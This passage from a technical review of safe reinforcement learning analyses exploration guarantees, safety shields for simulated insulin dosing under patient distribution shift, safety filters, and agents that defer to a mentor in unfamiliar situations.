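*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) starts from a known set of safe policies and makes similar assumptions about smoothness and noise. For a fixed number of episodes, its algorithm ignores reward and runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain. This narrows the error bars, so the algorithm can certify more policies as safe. It then pursues reward. The paper proves safety in every episode and near-optimal reward among the policies that this expansion can reach. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes contains the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64.

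ActSafe, using Gaussian processes on two small tasks, incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the model's average prediction and ignored its error bars did incur them, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. So even a good model did not prevent harm unless the agent took the model's possible errors into account. Doing so also lowered the final reward.

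For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with a newly initialised network and no other prior knowledge. They therefore allow a warm-up of 200,000 steps, under 5% of the training data, in which unsafe behaviour carries no penalty. They compare this to practice in a supervised setting. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the safety limits far less than model-free CPO and two other methods with world models. But this later record would not make up for any irreversible harm during the warm-up.

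*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) uses random samples of the dynamics instead of searching for the worst plausible dynamics. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws many candidate dynamics models from a Gaussian process, trims them to fit the data, and accepts a policy only if its safety cost is below the limit by a margin in every model. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, so a policy that is safe in all of them is very likely to be safe in reality.

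The paper's bound on how many samples are enough grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose the roughness bound is 1, and a random draw for a single variable has a 14% chance of landing close enough to the initial prediction. For 95% confidence, a system with two state variables then needs about 414 samples, and one with seven needs about 94 million. The Gaussian process experiments use 30 samples, and the neural-network experiments use five. The main experiments also draw a new sample at each time step, which is faster but isn't covered by the proof. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that the neural-network version is a heuristic that the theorems don't cover.

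On the real race car, the researchers collected 25,000 steps with a safe but slow policy, then let SBSRL learn for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It got more reward than the slow policy and kept collision costs under a budget of 15, which allows light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average of its networks' cost estimates had higher costs. On five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, SBSRL stayed within its limits in every episode and got more reward than SOOPER did from the same recorded data.

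| | SOOPER | ActSafe | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour known at the start | One fallback policy | A set of safe policies | At least one policy that is safe under every model the prior allows |
| Protection during an episode | Switch to the fallback policy | None beyond the choice of policy | None beyond the choice of policy |
| Exploration | Bonus for uncertainty, alongside reward | Uncertainty first, reward later | Maximises reward, but must gather a minimum of information |
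| Real race car | Five seeds, within the limit | Not tested | Three seeds, within the limit |

Starting from known safe policies can also limit which policies an agent can reach. Suppose a car can pass the tyres safely on the left or on the right, but every policy in between hits them. A car that starts on the left and changes its policy gradually can't get to the right-hand route without passing through unsafe policies. SBSRL's proof therefore guarantees near-optimal reward only among policies the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) has the same restriction, although its agent is as optimistic as possible within the safe region. That agent plans an informative route under one favourable version of the dynamics. The car then either follows the route as planned or deviates from it, which shows that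 this version was wrong.

### SafeDreamer and its successors

Most agents with learned world models have no such proofs. *SafeDreamer* (2023) plans inside a learned model and uses a Lagrangian penalty to limit cost, the measure of safety violations. It reports nearly zero cost at the end of training on Safety-Gymnasium using only camera images, which its authors believe was a first. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists SafeDreamer among the methods that ensure safety only once learning has converged and may break their limits before then. A variant of SafeDreamer generally did worse than ActSafe on both cost and reward in a comparison by As and colleagues that measured costs during learning.

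An agent can also end training with few violations because it does very little. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), SafeDreamer had very few violations but much lower rewards, and it learned nothing on two tasks with four-legged robots that model-free methods did learn. On one of these, it couldn't begin to collect data, because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the task can end sooner. The paper's world-model method, SPOWL, kept violations near zero with better rewards. The model-free method CVPO matched SPOWL's reward on one task, though with more violations.

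That comparison stopped every method at 5 million training steps, which probably favoured world models, because they usually learn more from each step. Wagner and colleagues gave their model-free methods 20 million steps. The results also depended on how strict the cost limit was. PPO-Lagrangian did worst on both reward and safety with a limit of 2, and considerably better with the usual limit of 25.

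Newer work moves more of the learning into simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies that act on images and instructions inside a learned model that generates video. It calls this approach "anticipatory", meaning that it avoids violations before they happen in the real world. The agents in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* also learned to drive entirely in simulation. Their model-free competitor took 50,000 unsafe steps, but this comparison overstates the benefit because that agent was maximising reward and not trying to avoid the grass. Training in a simulator also postpones the risk until the policy runs in the real world, where the simulator's accuracy limits how safe the policy is.

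### Whether the model or the fallback policy provides the guarantee

As with the baseline policies for small tables, an agent with a safe fallback policy can explore a little without any model. If each step costs at most 1, the fallback policy costs 5 per episode on average, and the budget is 25, then the agent can take any actions in the last 20 steps of every episode. SOOPER's model lets the agent explore earlier and for longer.

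The switching rule uses $Q_n$, an estimate of total cost, rather than a predicted next state. Model-free methods can learn such estimates too, so an agent with a trustworthy upper limit on this cost could apply the rule without a world model. That limit is hard to get for actions the agent has never taken. SOOPER gets it by assuming that the dynamics are smooth, simulating what follows an action and adding a penalty for error. A model-free learner could instead assume that similar actions have similar costs, as Massiani and colleagues' hovership learner does with its estimates of safety. That assumption would also be prior knowledge, and it might be harder to justify, because a small change in steering can turn a near miss into a crash.

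Wendl and colleagues' ablations (tests that change or remove one part at a time) suggest that the fallback policy can be quite crude. On a navigation task, a hand-written policy that only brakes also kept costs within the limit, though the agent learned more slowly than with a fallback policy that already knew how to reach goals. On another task, three fallback policies with different degrees of caution all worked. Learning was also safe when the researchers combined the switch with CRPO, but slower and less successful than with SOOPER. Safety during learning therefore doesn't seem to depend much on how the agent trains its new policy.

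Pessimism matters more. On the pole-balancing task, a higher penalty for uncertainty kept costs within the limit more consistently but gave lower rewards. None of the ablations removes only the switch, so they don't show how much it contributes to safety. SBSRL's results suggest that a pessimistic model can sometimes keep an agent safe without a switch. The neural-network versions of SOOPER and SBSRL are both built on MBPO, a standard method that has a similar ensemble but no pessimism about safety. MBPO exceeded the cost limit on some of the same tasks.

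In SOOPER's proof, the fallback policy and the model are both necessary. At the first step, safety depends entirely on the fallback policy, and even a well-calibrated model cannot make up for a bad one. Each time the car departs from the fallback policy, safety depends on the model's error bars. If these are too narrow, the car may switch to a good fallback policy only when it is already too close to the tyres to stop.

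## Insulin dosing for patients not seen in training

Unlike the race car, which drove on the same floor where it had learned, a medical policy usually has to treat new patients, who may respond quite differently to the same dose. Researchers call such a difference between training and later conditions distribution shift. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether policies that had learned to safely control one simulated diabetic's blood glucose could do the same for others. They then added a shield, a check that forecasts the effect of each proposed dose and discourages dangerous ones.

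### How much safety the policies lost

The simulator belongs to a family of glucose models that US regulators accept for preclinical trials. It covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each type has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast they absorb food. The agent can't observe these traits. Every five minutes it gets a glucose reading and 13 other numbers, such as how much insulin is still active, and recommends an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, either of which can be zero.

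Kwon and colleagues trained one policy with each of eight model-free algorithms for every combination of diabetes type and age group. The algorithms enforce a safety constraint through Lagrange multipliers, trust regions and similar methods. Each policy was trained on a single patient in one-day episodes for five million steps, about 48 years of simulated time. The researchers then ran it for seven days on each of the other nine patients in the group, with no further training.

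Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Readings below 70 (hypoglycaemia) are the more urgent danger. The risk index also counts how far glucose strays. For a reading $G$ it is

$$r=10\,f(G)^2,\qquad f(G)=1.509\,\big[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big],$$

averaged over the run. It is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and just under 8 at both 70 and 180. Readings of 50 and 250 both score about 22, so a drop of 20 below the range counts as much as a rise of 70 above it.

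| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
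| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The study's safety targets are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none of them met either on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, which for CPO is about two and a half hours a day. PCPO controlled glucose badly even in its training patient, so its safety had little room to fall.

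Both sets of figures come from seven-day runs, so run length doesn't explain the fall. The fall doesn't contradict any theorem, because these algorithms are designed only to limit expected cost in the environment they train in. Training on one patient is a harsh condition, which the researchers chose because data on individual patients are scarce. They didn't try training on several patients, which might have narrowed the gap.

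### How the predictive shield works

The shield leaves the trained policy unchanged and adjusts its choices at each step:

1. The policy gives a probability to every combination of insulin dose and meal size.
2. If glucose is below 60, the shield strongly favours a rescue snack of about 15 grams of carbohydrate and discourages all insulin. This rule doesn't use a forecast.
3. If glucose is at least 80, the shield takes the policy's most likely doses, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair over the next two hours.
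4. It flags a pair if the forecast drops below 80 at any point or rises above an upper threshold, which is set below 180. The distance from the real limits of 70 and 180 is a margin for forecasting errors.
5. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of each flagged pair's probability and rescales. The policy then picks an action from the adjusted probabilities.

The forecasts come from a learned world model. It contains several neural networks that predict how glucose will change, and it combines their predictions using weights fitted to the patient's records. Suppose one network predicts that a dose will lower glucose by 60 and another predicts 20. If this patient's glucose has been falling by about 30, weights of one quarter on the first prediction and three quarters on the second would match. Fitting the weights is a short calculation, so the networks don't need retraining for each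 patient.

Step 5 makes a bad action less likely but doesn't forbid it. Subtracting 5 divides a pair's weight by about 148. If the policy gives a flagged dose 90% and a safe one 10%, the flagged dose drops to about 6%. If the policy gives the flagged dose 99.9%, it still has an 87% chance. Lowering that to 0.03% takes a penalty of 15. The shield also never forecasts the effects of the policy's less likely doses, and penalising the likely ones makes these unchecked doses more likely.

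The predictive check pauses when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in this range made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending rescue snacks. The simulator rejects insulin when glucose is below 70, but between 70 and 80, a patient whose glucose is falling is protected only by a fixed rule that discourages larger doses.

That rule applies from 70 to 180, so the shield is partly a fixed-rule system. The study doesn't test the rule without the forecasts, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from prediction.

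### Gains and failures

On the new patients, the shield increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Diabetes type | Average over eight algorithms | Largest change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | +4.5 | +8.1 (PPO-Lagrangian) | −0.2 (CUP) |
| Type 2, pump | +7.8 | +14.2 (PPO-Lagrangian) | +2.0 (PCPO) |
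| Type 2, no pump | +4.4 | +11.8 (CRPO) | +0.7 (TRPO-Lagrangian) |

With the shield, CPO reached 95% time in range on type 2 patients with pumps. The results are averages over only three random seeds, and some are very uncertain. RCPO gained 12.7 points on the same patients, reaching a score of 84% with a standard deviation of 10 points. CRPO's 11.8-point gain has a reported standard deviation of zero, which suggests it may rest on a single run.

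A separate test that varied how much of the advice patients followed also gives reason to expect smaller gains. Even when patients followed all of it, the shield improved CPO's time in range by only 3.5 points, less than half of CPO's average gain in the main results. The improvement was 4.2 points when they followed 75% of recommendations and 3.6 when they followed half.

The shield can't make up for a bad policy, because it only adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy suggests. PCPO stayed below 46% time in range for every type of diabetes. For patients without pumps, the shield also made glucose swing more widely under three of the algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the rescue snacks, which raise glucose suddenly.

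They also compared it with a shield that uses fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps. These rules block insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, force a snack below 70, and force a correcting dose above 250 if little insulin is active. The next table gives results for type 1 patients. It uses a second set of figures from the study, which differs slightly from the first. "Lows" and "highs" are the reported rates of readings below 70 and above 180.

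| Shield | CPO: time in range | Lows | Highs | PPO-Lagrangian: time in range | Lows | Highs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented lows by withholding insulin, and glucose then rose too far. The paper treats this as a failure because the overall risk index usually got worse. But lows are the more urgent harm, and these few clinical rules, which use no forecasts, left fewer of them than the predictive shield in 21 of the 24 combinations. The shield's learned model was better at avoiding lows without causing as many highs.

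### What the theorem guarantees

The study's theorem concerns a forecaster that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the forecast period. If the shield permits an action only when the lowest forecast is at least $70+\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{\tau\in[t,\,t+H]}G_\tau(a)\ge 70\Big)\ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $G_\tau(a)$ is the true glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and $H$ is the length of the forecast. The proof is a subtraction. With $\varepsilon=10$, a permitted dose has a forecast of at least 80, and if the forecast is at most 10 too high, the true value is at least 70. The same argument works for highs.

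The theorem's guarantee covers one decision and the two hours after it. A seven-day run has 2,016 decisions, so even a small $\alpha$ allows many failures. The probability also includes the occasions when the shield blocks the dose. Suppose a certain dose always causes low blood sugar and the forecaster misses this 5% of the time. The theorem holds with $\alpha=5\%$, yet the patient has low blood sugar every time the shield lets that dose through.

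The implemented shield doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, since it lets flagged actions through with reduced probability, checks only some doses and pauses between 60 and 80. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster is accurate, much as SOOPER's proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the error bars. Kwon and colleagues chose the margin of 10 because it is roughly twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. Whether that error applies to new patients depends on the forecaster's training data.

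### How new the patients were to the forecaster

The forecaster may have been trained on data from the nine test patients, although the policies were not. The researchers trained it on 15 days of simulated records for each age group, with a trained CPO policy choosing the doses, and evaluated it on five further days. They don't specify whether the training records included the test patients.

The forecaster used some data from each test patient, because it fits its weights to stretches of that patient's history and the glucose readings that followed. Until there is enough history to make a forecast, the shield relies on its fixed rules, so the forecaster is never used for a patient it has no data on.

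This fitting reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with using one set of weights for everyone with the same type of diabetes. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from what the networks learned beforehand, which makes it more important to know whose records they learned from.

The average error was 2.8 mg/dL on the five further days. On what the paper calls the "unseen test set", it ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeded the shield's safety margin of 10 mg/dL.

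If the networks had trained on the test patients, the small error may be the relevant one, but then the setting was new to the policy and not the shield. If they hadn't, the setting was new to both, and the margin was too small for many patients. Either way, the study doesn't show that the theorem's guarantee holds for patients who are new to the forecaster. The measured gains are still real, and a shield can help on average even when its forecasts are too inaccurate for a useful guarantee.

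Even the unfamiliar patients are simulated with the same physiological model, using different parameters. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and that the shield would need to be validated on clinical data before use on real patients.

### Shields that are told what has changed

A shield can be reliable in a changed environment if someone gives it information about the change. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent in two small gridworlds using Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also records where each move led and trains on those records. They then put obstacles across the best route in one world and kept a gate closed until the third time step in the other. Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and crashed in both worlds.

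The shield is given a fallback controller and a safety model that identifies which moves would now cause a collision. A simple version that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented all collisions, but left the agent stuck in front of the new obstacles for ever. The predictive version looks a few steps ahead. If the planned route is unsafe, it copies the nearby Q-values and updates them by practising in the agent's learned model, with the shield correcting every unsafe move. It then acts on the updated values. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a way round the obstacles, and the agent's routes were on average about 6% longer than the best possible.

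The agent's safety came from the supplied information, and the learned model made it more useful. Jin and colleagues' proof that the agent never violates its constraints depends only on the safety model and the fallback controller. The shield already had information about the obstacles, so it faced no shift. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also takes the set of allowed actions from a supplied rule, but it studies the shift between stored and live training data.

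### A shield that relies on learned values

Some shields check an estimate of total future cost instead of predicting what will happen next. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds one to an agent that adapts to a new task by reading the record of its recent attempts, with its network weights frozen. Four networks estimate how much cost the agent will incur from now on if it takes a given action, and the shield compares the highest estimate with the remaining cost budget. If an action would exceed the remaining budget by 2 units, the shield multiplies that action's weight by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Actions within budget keep their full weight.

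This resembles SOOPER's switching rule, but it has no trusted fallback policy or proven upper bound on cost. The shield relies on training across many related tasks and on the costs the agent has already incurred in the current one. A learned dynamics model helps shape the networks' internal representation during training, but the shield doesn't use it to choose actions.

The researchers tested the shield on five simulated benchmarks. In three, the goals and obstacles were near the centre during training but closer to the edges during testing, where the agent couldn't see them and had to find them by experience. The other two used new target speeds from the same range as in training. On the simplest navigation task, the shield reduced average cost per episode from 1.66 to 0.87 and increased reward by 46% compared with the unshielded agent. On a task with a running robot, it reduced cost by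 81% but also reduced reward by 39%.

On two of the tasks with moved obstacles, the shielded agent's cost was higher than the unshielded agent's at first and fell below it only in the second or third episode. The shielded agent had to incur some cost before its estimates fitted the new layout, which would be too late if the first collision were irreversible. The paper proves that the safety margin can't shrink in one step by more than the errors in the cost estimates and the latent dynamics model. It explicitly doesn't claim that the shielded agent is safe over a whole run.

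### Model-free learning inside a safety filter

A good enough filter can make any learning algorithm safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. If the agent starts inside that set and the dynamics never change, it stays safe throughout training, whatever it tries. A model-free learner inside the filter can also do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. To the learner, the filter is part of an environment in which every action is safe, and the filter never removes a safe option.

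In the theorem, the filter contains all the prior knowledge. For the experiments, the researchers first used two million simulator steps to train a cautious fallback policy and a measure of how safe each state is. They built two filters from these and let a model-free agent learn two driving tasks in Safety-Gymnasium.

One filter simulates each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action if the car can stop safely within 100 steps. It had no violations in training on either task over five random seeds. The other filter looks up the learned safety value without simulating ahead. It had some violations because the values were only approximate, though fewer than CPO or an agent with no filter. With either filter, the agent's final reward was at least as high as the unfiltered agent's.

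This comparison favours prediction over learned values, but Oh and colleagues had an accurate simulator of the car, knew that a stopped car is safe, and didn't change the car or its surroundings after building the filters. In the diabetes study, the forecaster had to predict how a particular patient would respond, and stopping insulin doesn't make every patient safe.

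## An agent that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations

If a doctor were available to choose the dose for every unusual patient, an insulin agent would only need to recognize which patients were unusual, not forecast their glucose. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell prove a theorem based on this idea in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their result is probably the strongest case that an agent can guarantee safety without a predictive model.

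At each time step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$ that describes its situation. It either chooses an action $y_t$ itself or asks the mentor what they would do and does the same. Each action has a payoff $\mu_t$, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step if none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

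The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret over $T$ steps is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. If the mentor would survive with 99% probability and the agent with 97%, the regret is 0.02. The goal is that as $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor go to zero. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step goes to zero, which allows the total regret to keep growing.

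### Why asking rarely is not enough

To act without asking, the agent needs some reason to think that earlier advice applies to its present situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume *local generalisation*:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the agent is in situation $x$ and follows the mentor's advice for $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's would be in $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If the mentor always picks the safest action, this bound follows from a Lipschitz condition like the rover's.

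Even with this assumption, any agent whose share of questions goes to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, which means the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This is true even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss in each section decides which of two actions is right. The right action is safe throughout the section. The wrong one is safe at the edges, but its danger rises toward the middle as fast as $L$ allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses can be independent, so advice in one section reveals nothing about the others.

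Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, $L$ is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. The agent gets no advice in at least 9,000 of them and is wrong about half the time there, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each has an average risk of one in 40,000, so the chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000. With a million sections, each would be too narrow for the danger to build up, and the agent would have about an 88% chance of survival. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

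### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The mentor's policy in this proof becomes more complicated without limit as the run gets longer. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complicated, in one of two senses.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every possible combination of answers. Consider rules of the form "do a biopsy if the spot on the X-ray is larger than some size". A single spot can get a yes or a no, depending on the size chosen. But no rule gives a yes for a smaller spot and a no for a larger one, so the VC dimension is 1.

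The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing each input based on the learner's earlier answers. The correct answers must always fit some policy in the class. For the biopsy rules, the dimension is infinite because the opponent can keep picking the midpoint of the range still undecided.

The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or both a finite VC dimension and *smooth* inputs. Inputs are smooth if no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, a region containing 1% of the possible inputs has a probability of at most 10%, so an opponent can't keep aiming at the exact size where the rule changes.

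Under either condition, the algorithm's regret and its share of questions both go to zero. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the mentor's class, all with equal weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
3. Otherwise it draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and takes that candidate's action as its proposal.
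4. It searches its record of advice for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended the proposed action. If even that one is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
5. If the situation is close enough, the agent carries out the proposal.

Suppose the mentor has recommended waiting for a patient with a 3 mm spot, $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, and the agent asks the mentor when the nearest case with matching advice is more than 0.2 mm away. The next patient has a 3.1 mm spot, and the agent proposes waiting. The earlier case is 0.1 mm away, so the agent acts without asking. Even if the mentor would have done a biopsy, waiting adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

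Then a patient arrives with a 9 mm spot, and the agent again proposes waiting. The closest case in which the mentor advised waiting differs by 6 mm, which allows an extra risk of up to 0.06, so the agent asks. The mentor recommends a biopsy. If the next patient has an 8.9 mm spot, the agent can do a biopsy without asking. But if it proposes waiting, it asks again, even though it has just seen an almost identical case, because the mentor has never recommended waiting for a spot of similar size.

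The candidate weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits how much each mistake adds to the risk. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one feature, such as the size of the spot, makes about 100 mistakes in a million steps, and each adds about one in 10,000 to the risk. The regret is then about 0.01, and the agent asks the mentor on about 10% of steps.

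The agent doesn't need to know $L$. If $L$ is ten times larger than expected, the agent behaves the same way, but the bound on its regret is ten times weaker. The rover, by contrast, can drive onto unsafe ground if its assumed constant is too small.

### Irreversible dynamics

This first result compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so if the agent has already put itself in a dangerous situation, it is compared with a mentor who starts from that situation. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent using a slightly different version of the algorithm can. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the start.

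In the heaven-and-hell problem, an agent that enters hell when the mentor would have entered heaven has a regret of $T-1$. The new algorithm avoids this by asking the mentor at the first step, because its record of advice is still empty and no situation is familiar yet.

The proof first converts a standard learner, which receives the correct answer after every step, into one that receives only the answers it asks for. It then uses the distance check to turn this learner into one that avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

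That last stage works because the agent never sees payoffs. Its behaviour therefore satisfies the bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalisation, including those chosen afterwards to measure the probability of moving into particular sets of states. If the agent does almost as well as the mentor on all of these, it must visit states with nearly the same probabilities. With one feature, the loss of reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$, which is about 3% of the steps when $T$ is one million.

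Local generalisation now applies to the dynamics. In a given state, the mentor's action and the action the mentor recommended in a similar state must lead to similar probabilities for the next state. The agent never calculates these probabilities, but the theorem depends on them.

### Mentors for agents that have world models

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which has a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies its mentor might have. Like Inq, Mentee is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, in this case about either the environment or the mentor. But it explores by handing control to the mentor. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

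An agent that is confident but wrong about the patient with the 9 mm spot would expect to learn little from the mentor, so it would probably act alone. A distance check would make it ask the mentor regardless of its confidence.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided it doesn't become ever more farsighted. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee doesn't count the harm done by earlier disasters. They state that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

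In the grid of traps and reward dispensers, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed the three exploring agents and this mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, but the result does show a benefit of having a world model. Once the mentor has led Mentee past a dispenser, Mentee can work out that it should go back. The theorems about the agent with the distance check guarantee only that it matches the mentor.

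*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also proves that an agent can do better than its advisor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it has at least a small probability of taking the best action. The agent regularly samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the advisor might take the same action in that state. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act for that step.

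An advisor that chose at random among safe actions would be enough for the agent to earn near-optimal reward in the long run. The agent has a world model, but it tests whether an action is safe by predicting the advisor's action rather than the next state. The proof covers only finitely many states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues point out that when there are finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about all of them.

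### How much the guarantee covers

The bounds on the distance-checking agent weaken quickly as the number of features grows, because the agent has to collect advice across the whole range of possible situations. With ten features, the newer bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls as $T^{-1/22}$. Leaving out constants, the bound is 53% after a million steps and takes $10^{22}$ steps to reach 10%. At a thousand steps per second, this would take about 300 billion years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in this case and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

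*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* also gives a second algorithm, for inputs with a single feature, whose bound is useful in a finite run. The algorithm divides the range of possible inputs into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. After using an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in two and asks again in the half that has no advice. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the mentor follows a rule with one cut-off, like the biopsy rule. Over a million steps, the agent can ask on at most 16% of them and have a chance of catastrophe at most 0.4 percentage points above the mentor's. This holds even if an opponent chooses every input.

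The guarantee is unusually robust to distribution shift because it holds even when an opponent chooses the inputs, so new situations don't have to resemble old ones. But the agent can only be as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in unfamiliar conditions, an agent with zero regret does too. A doctor acting as the mentor will still answer questions about a disease they have never seen, and the agent can't tell that these answers are worse than the others. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the technology.

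The mentor also has to be available before the agent acts. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. Their agent does not need a supervisor. It acts only within a trusted region around a familiar situation and otherwise does nothing, which is always a safe option for it.

### Whether agents notice that a situation is unfamiliar

The theorems assume that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a trained agent recognises unfamiliar situations in CoinRun, a video game where a character has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test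 levels, acted as the mentor.

Asking for help improved the scores. But an agent that asked when it was unsure which action to take usually asked at the wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. A detector that looked for unusual images or unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation did only about as well as random asking.

To find out why, the researchers trained two rules for asking directly on the test levels. With a rule based on the game's images, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With a rule based only on the agent's internal representation, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. This second rule had learned to trigger requests near ledges instead. The researchers concluded that the agent's representation didn't include the coin. During training the agent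 could succeed by running right, so it didn't need to represent the coin. A distance check based on that representation would treat a coin in the middle of the level as familiar.

In a larger test, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments. The agents trained without access to the expert and then faced unfamiliar tasks. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of the best achievable results.

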